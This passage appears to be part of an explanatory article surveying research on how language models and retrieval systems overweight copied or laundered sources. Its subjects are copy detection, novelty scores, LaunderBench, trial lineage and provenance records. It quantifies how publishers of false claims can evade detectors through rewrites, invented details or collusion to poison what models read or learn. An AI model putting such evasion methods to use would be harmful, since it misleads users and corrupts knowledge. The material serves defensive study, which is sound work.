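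The researchers would also need to record which pages entered the prompt. If the 20 copies took every place and kept out the contradicting page, the search step would be at fault. If that page was included and the model still gave the copies' answer, the model would be at fault, as in the repetition bias measured with fixed prompts. The researchers could test whether the chatbot gives independent reports more weight than copies by adding claims that are each supported by 20 pages from separate fictional investigations. Each page would need a traceable account of who had gathered its information.

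A private collection would not reproduce how commercial search engines rank pages. To study that ranking, researchers could use the network's existing stories. They could use CheckFirst's public dashboard of the network's articles to count how many sites carried each claim, then compare claims with equal outside coverage but different numbers of copies. Equal coverage matters because other outlets have probably also reported or debunked a story that the network runs on fifty sites.

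## Counting origins instead of pages, and the limits of doing so

The discounted vote that Dong and colleagues proposed in 2009 requires structured data, so news articles and blog posts need other methods. A system that answers questions from such pages can merge copies before a model reads them, label the remaining pages that share an origin, or consult records of where each page got its information. Fine-tuning the model against repetition bias is another option, but it leaves the evidence unchanged.

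### One report per copy chain

Metales and colleagues tested merging on a model that keeps learning from the news. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 a simulated 30-day stream of reports, and a rule decided which claims it would train on. Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half of the true claims had one origin, 30% had two and 20% had three.

In some runs, an origin published a lie that ten sites then either copied word for word or reworded. In others, two sources agreed on the lie beforehand and published it separately, which the team calls collusion. The team also simulated the copy detector using the detection rates it had measured on real articles, which were 92% for lightly edited reprints and zero for rewrites.

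Some rules counted reports or copy chains. Others used one of the four judges from the team's earlier tests, and the judge read either all the reports so far or only the earliest report in each detected chain. The table shows the percentage of claims each rule accepted.

| Rule | True claims | Lies with ten copies | Lies with ten rewrites | Lies by collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
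| At least two detected chains | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 28 | 56 | 64 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 35 | 64 | 28 |
| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| phi4, one per chain | 50 | 33 | 67 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all reports | 85 | 75 | 80 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one per chain | 84 | 65 | 80 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reports | 69 | 63 | not tested | not tested |
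| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one per chain | 67 | 47 | not tested | not tested |

Requiring three reports let through every copied lie and rejected three-quarters of the true claims. Requiring two chains instead still let through 57% of the copied lies, because the detector links all ten copies only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). Otherwise it misses at least one, and the missed copy looks like a second origin. Publishing more copies therefore helps the liar, who would succeed 81% of the time with 20. To limit a liar with ten copies to a 5% chance of success, the detector would have to link 99.5% of copies.

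A missed copy does less damage when a judge decides, because the judge reads two reports instead of ten. Showing judges one report per chain cut the share of copied lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points and the share of truths they accepted by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it accepts most claims after a single report.

Once a rule had accepted a lie, further copies made little difference. The student learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy and 83% when it trained on each claim once. The extra copies probably mattered little because the student took eight training steps on every batch of 16 reports and kept rehearsing claims it had already accepted. Models don't get this rehearsal in ordinary pretraining.

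### Recognising rewrites by their names and numbers

A rewrite changes the wording but usually keeps the names, dates and figures, whereas a reporter who covers the same event separately usually finds new ones. Metales and colleagues used this difference to detect rewrites. For an earlier report o and a later report r on a similar topic, the novelty of r is

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

E(r) is the set of distinct names, dates, numbers and quotations in r, and E(r) \ E(o) contains those that don't appear in o. The program treats r as a copy of o if r's novelty is below 0.4.

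Suppose an agency story mentions Harbour Bridge, Mayor Tom Reyes, Monday and $4 million. The table shows the test's results for five hypothetical later reports.

| Later report | Items also in the agency story | New items | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rewrite | Harbour Bridge, Tom Reyes, Monday, $4 million | none | 0 | Copy |
| A rewrite with invented details | Harbour Bridge, Tom Reyes, Monday, $4 million | Ana Holt, 1931, 12,000 | 0.43 | Separate |
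| A report by a journalist who interviewed the bridge's engineer | Harbour Bridge, Monday | Ana Holt, 1931, 12,000 | 0.6 | Separate |
| A rewrite with a local shopkeeper's reaction | Harbour Bridge, Tom Reyes, Monday | Lee Marsh, Quay Street | 0.4 | Separate |
| A report that the mayor denies the closure | Harbour Bridge, Tom Reyes, Monday | none | 0 | Copy |

The last row is a serious error because merging would remove the only report that contradicts the agency story. The test compares items and ignores the claims made about them.

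To test the method, the team had three models each rewrite the same 200 articles. Text similarity linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals. The novelty test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. When the team told phi4 to add three or four invented details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

Two of the authors then labelled 250 pairs of articles that seemed to cover the same event, without seeing the program's scores. They agreed on 225 pairs, including 100 pairs of independent reports and 63 pairs with a common source. The test wrongly flagged one of the 100 independent pairs, but it recognised only 11 (17%) of the 63 with a common source. Journalists who rework an agency story or press release usually add names and figures of their own, as in the shopkeeper example, so the test misses most of these cases even though it catches machine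 rewrites of one article.

A long-established method that compares weighted word counts separated phi4's rewrites from the 100 independent pairs as well as the novelty test did. Embedding models, which turn a text into numbers that represent its meaning, rated independent reports of an event almost as similar to the original as they rated rewrites. Bara tested a program that grouped reports by the similarity of their explanations. Each case had four reports, drawn from either one document or four. Wording the explanations differently raised the average number of groups by 1.4, while using four documents instead of one raised it by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. Bara designed this as an artificial stress test, so it doesn't show how often such programs fail in practice.

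### The run on real articles

The detector's misses tend to cluster. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the novelty test missed 6% of the copies. If the misses had been independent, about 46% of the sets of ten would have had at least one undetected copy. Only 15% did, because evasion depended more on the original article than on the particular rewrite. This clustering helps the defender, since missing several copies of one lie does little more harm than missing one.

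The team then ran the actual detectors on 15,084 news articles, each with an inserted sentence that stated a true or false claim. A report joined a chain if its wording or named items matched those of an earlier report. The figures are again percentages of claims accepted.

| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Rewritten lies | Rewritten lies with invented details | Lies by collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
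| phi4, all reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| phi4, one per chain | 49 | 9 | 14 | 34 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2, all reports | 34 | 56 | 62 | 62 | 30 |
| Llama 3.2, one per chain | 24 | 7 | 9 | 25 | 30 |
| At least two chains, no judge | 50 | 1 | 10 | 45 | 99 |

The result for copied lies is partly circular because the same text detector originally found those copy chains. The figures for rewritten lies don't have this problem, but those lies all shared the same 20 networks. The judges read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, so the run is a fuller test of the detectors than of how models read articles.

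Merging copies lowered the share of true claims that Llama 3.2 accepted by ten points, because repetition had led it to accept true claims as well as false ones. This loss may be smaller for a system that answers ordinary questions. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving a model up to five copies of a document, instead of one, did not generally make its answers more correct. The exceptions were a 1-billion-parameter model, which did slightly better with two or three copies, and a 3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse with five.

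### Telling the model which pages share an origin

Merging doesn't help when pages with different wording cite one another back to a single weak source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models allow for this when the citations are visible. It uses 100 scenarios about invented subjects, each with five pages. In one, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of a place called Veramoor, but the citations lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. In some scenarios, the pages form a single chain of citations. In others, every page cites the origin directly, or the pages form two chains that look separate but lead to the same origin.

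For 96 of the scenarios, a matching control backed the same claim with at least two independent primary records, so a model that rejected everything would do well on the scenarios with weak origins but badly on the controls. Another model judged whether each answer presented the claim as established.

Jiao and colleagues also ran a stricter test with 100 pairs of page sets. All the pages had the same neutral style, and the two sets in a pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages traced back to one record or two. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model presented the claim as established.

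| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70 | 100 | 72 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 53 | 97 | 76 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| o3 | 5 | 100 | 12 | 71 |
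| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 100 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 96 | 4 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 79 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 50 |

Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet rarely accepted a weak origin, but they accepted most of the neutral page sets with one origin. They responded to signs of weakness in the origin's text and largely ignored the citations. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus changed their answers decisively when the citations changed. Among the six models that accepted weak origins most often, 79% of the answers accepting a weak origin gave agreement among several sources as a reason.

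The team then gave GPT-4o-mini more information on 30 of the weak-origin scenarios. When the prompt included the citation graph, the model still presented 22 of the 30 claims as established, although the graph contained everything needed to conclude that their sources were weak or circular. The number fell to six when the prompt listed the ultimate origins, and to zero when it stated that the claim's source was weak or circular.

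When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified 97 of the 100 weak origins. When it had to answer from only its own written summary, it presented 76 of the claims as established. Attaching its verdict on the source to the summary cut that number to three. This matters for systems in which one model reads the pages and another writes the answer. With correct verdicts from Claude Opus, four OpenAI models accepted none of the weak-origin claims and all of the controls. But the models followed wrong verdicts almost as closely. When a weaker model had wrongly marked a weak origin as independent, they presented the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases.

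Every page in these scenarios showed its citations, but on the web a system must first work out which page copied which. Links, publication dates and similar wording can help, but each can be missing or misleading. The search may also fail to return the origin. In a small test with 30 scenarios, showing only the pages that repeated a weak origin led GPT-4o-mini to present 23 claims as established and Claude Haiku to present five.

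Jiao and colleagues also tested ten real cases of circular reporting, including the "Brazilian aardvark". When given only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented five of them as established and Claude Opus presented none. When one page explaining or debunking each claim was added, GPT-4o-mini also presented none as established. Some of the cases may have been in Opus's training data, which is why the main tests used invented subjects.

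### Two papers from one trial

In medicine, trial registration numbers often make a common origin easy to identify. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models use that information. They built 14 sets of evidence, each about one medical claim. In several sets, they added a paper from either the same trial as the earlier evidence or a different one.

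One set concerned erenumab, a drug used to prevent migraine. The initial evidence was the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The team asked GPT-5.5 which of two further papers, a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a trial called ARISE, came from an independent trial. The model correctly chose ARISE in all ten attempts. But when the team gave it the later STRIVE analysis in separate calls and asked for an overall judgement of the evidence, it marked that analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

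GPT-5.5 did the same in the other two sets of this kind in the original test. It handled exact repeats correctly, so it erred only when a new paper with new wording came from an old trial. A second paper from the same trial can add information, such as a longer follow-up, but it cannot confirm the result in a new group of patients. The 15 errors came from repeated attempts on only three sets, so they are closer to three observations than 15.

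In two later sets, the prompt showed each paper's trial identifier and told the model to combine the evidence by trial, which is Cochrane's rule for its reviewers. The error fell from four of five attempts to none in both sets, and GPT-5.5 still gave credit to the independent trial. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making the error in every attempt. Krishna and colleagues supplied the identifiers, so their test doesn't show whether a model could group papers correctly without them.

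GPT-5.5 was among the best models at following citations in LaunderBench, but it failed here until the prompt included the grouping instruction. Testing whether a model can identify a common source is therefore a poor substitute for testing its final answers.

### Recording origins and comparing them

A system doesn't have to infer where its information came from if it keeps a record. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose such records for AI agents that keep a memory between sessions. An agent may save several summaries of one web page and later treat them as agreement. In the proposed record, an arrow leads from each piece of information to everything that derives from it. The roots of an item are the sources at the start of the arrows that lead to it. Two items u and v are independent only if

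Roots(u) ≠ ∅, Roots(v) ≠ ∅ and Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

Each item must have at least one recorded root, and the items must have no root in common. The table applies this rule to newspapers like those in the opening example.

| Two reports | Roots of the first | Roots of the second | Independent under the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one morning paper | reporter A | reporter A | No |
| Two papers that printed one agency story | agency reporter | agency reporter | No |
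| Two papers whose reporters worked separately | reporter A | reporter B | Yes |
| One paper that printed an agency story, and one that printed it and interviewed a witness | agency reporter | agency reporter, witness | No |
| Two papers whose reporters phoned the same press officer, with only the reporters on record | reporter A | reporter B | Yes |
| Two papers with no record of their sources | none | none | No |

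The rule gives the right answer in the first three rows. In the fourth, it leaves out the witness, who is a real second source. In the fifth, it gives two sources instead of one because the record doesn't go back far enough.

A record would also settle which of the five agreeing websites had copied the claim. When each later site had an 80% chance of copying the first, the claim had a 43% chance of being true. If a record showed that all four later sites had copied, that chance would be 31%. If it showed that one of them had checked the claim itself, there would be two origins and the chance would be 64%.

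He and Yu tested their program on 24 hand-written cases. In 19, an agent was about to state something without adequate support, sometimes because several records had the same root. The program blocked 17 of these statements, qualified the other two, and allowed all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule based only on source labels stopped one of the 19. The tests show that the program follows its rules when someone supplies the roots, but they involved no language model or search for real sources. He and Yu also stress that support under these rules does not make a claim true.

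Existing standards cover part of what such a record needs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping for AI agents, discusses PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how data came about. PROV can record that one document derives from another, but it cannot directly record that a document supports or contradicts a claim. To count a claim's origins, a system needs both kinds of information for each statement in a document, since one article can combine a paragraph from a news agency with an original interview.

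Records can also be false. Bara points out that if a system gives more weight to independent evidence, people gain by hiding what they copied. Honest sources may also have reasons for secrecy. A journalist, for example, may want to show that two reports come from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs might make this possible, but leaves the design of such a system open.

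### What origin counts get wrong

Much true news starts with one reporter, one agency or one official announcement, and a rule that requires two origins blocks all of it. When Metales and colleagues raised the share of true claims with a single origin from 50% to 80%, the rule that required two chains accepted only 22% of the true claims, down from 50%. A system can avoid this by treating a single origin as limited evidence instead of rejecting the claim.

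Wrongly merging independent sources hides real corroboration. In the run on real articles, the detectors merged 12 of 1,038 independent chains (1.2%) with others. In the simulated stream, raising the rate of wrong merges from 5% to 30% cut the share of true claims that phi4 accepted from 49% to 42%. Claims with only two independent reports would lose the most, because a wrong merge removes half of their support.

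Collusion defeats all the copy detectors the team tested, because colluding sources don't copy each other. The rule that required two chains accepted 99% of such lies on real articles, and merging hardly changed phi4's rate. A record of derivation also fails if both liars list themselves as original sources. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns the outlets, when they published and which errors they share, but they did not test these signals. Hilltop's affiliation test shows how easily an owner can evade a check based on addresses. Two people who agree on a story in private may leave no evidence that they did.

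Honest sources can also share an error. Bara notes that two sensors can suffer from the same interference and two surveys can draw on the same unrepresentative population. Separate roots mean only that nobody recorded a link between the sources, so their errors may still be related.

### Discarding copies or discounting them

Merging gives every copy after the first a weight of zero, while discounting gives a group of related reports somewhat more weight than one report. The discount can follow Clemen and Winkler's formula, under which m reports with correlation ρ are worth m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)] independent ones.

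Bara tested the difference in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model, which read memos about an invented company and estimated its revenue. Each method was meant to produce ranges that contained the true revenue 95% of the time. A method that treated 32 readings of one memo as independent evidence did so only 26% of the time. A method that allowed for the shared memo reached 85% or more, and also allowing for the model's tendency to repeat its own reading errors raised this to 94–95%. Bara estimates that the 32 readings held only about as much information as 1.2 independent reports, so discarding 31 of them would have lost little.

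Discarding related reports loses more when they contain separate work, such as when several newspapers add their own interviews to an agency story. *Split the Labor* (2026) proposes grouping sources that share an origin and applying the discount within each group. For example, ten newspapers might run versions of one agency story while two others investigate for themselves. The table gives the total weight of these 12 reports as an equivalent number of independent reports.

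| Method | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 12 | 12 |
| Apply one discount to all 12 pages | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Discount only within the agency group | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Keep one report per origin | 3 | 3 |

Discounting every page equally underweights the two investigations most, since they deserve full weight. Grouping the pages avoids this, but the result depends on ρ, which *Split the Labor* does not estimate. The paper also does not test its rule for forming groups.

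The formula is also only approximate for yes-or-no claims. For the three agreeing reports that Shao and colleagues analysed, it gives a weight of 1.88 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, slightly above the exact weights of 1.70 and 1.27. It does worse when the reports disagree. If two reports are yes and one is no, the exact weight equals one yes report at any correlation below 1, but the formula's discount at a correlation of 0.6 would cut this to less than half a report.

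For verbatim copies and machine rewrites of one article, keeping a single report is simpler than discounting and nearly as accurate. Discounting makes more sense for articles that share a source but add their own reporting, and the novelty test mostly fails to link these. Setting ρ too low would let copies inflate the count again. A thousand copies count as only 1.1 reports at a ρ of 0.9, but as almost ten at 0.1.
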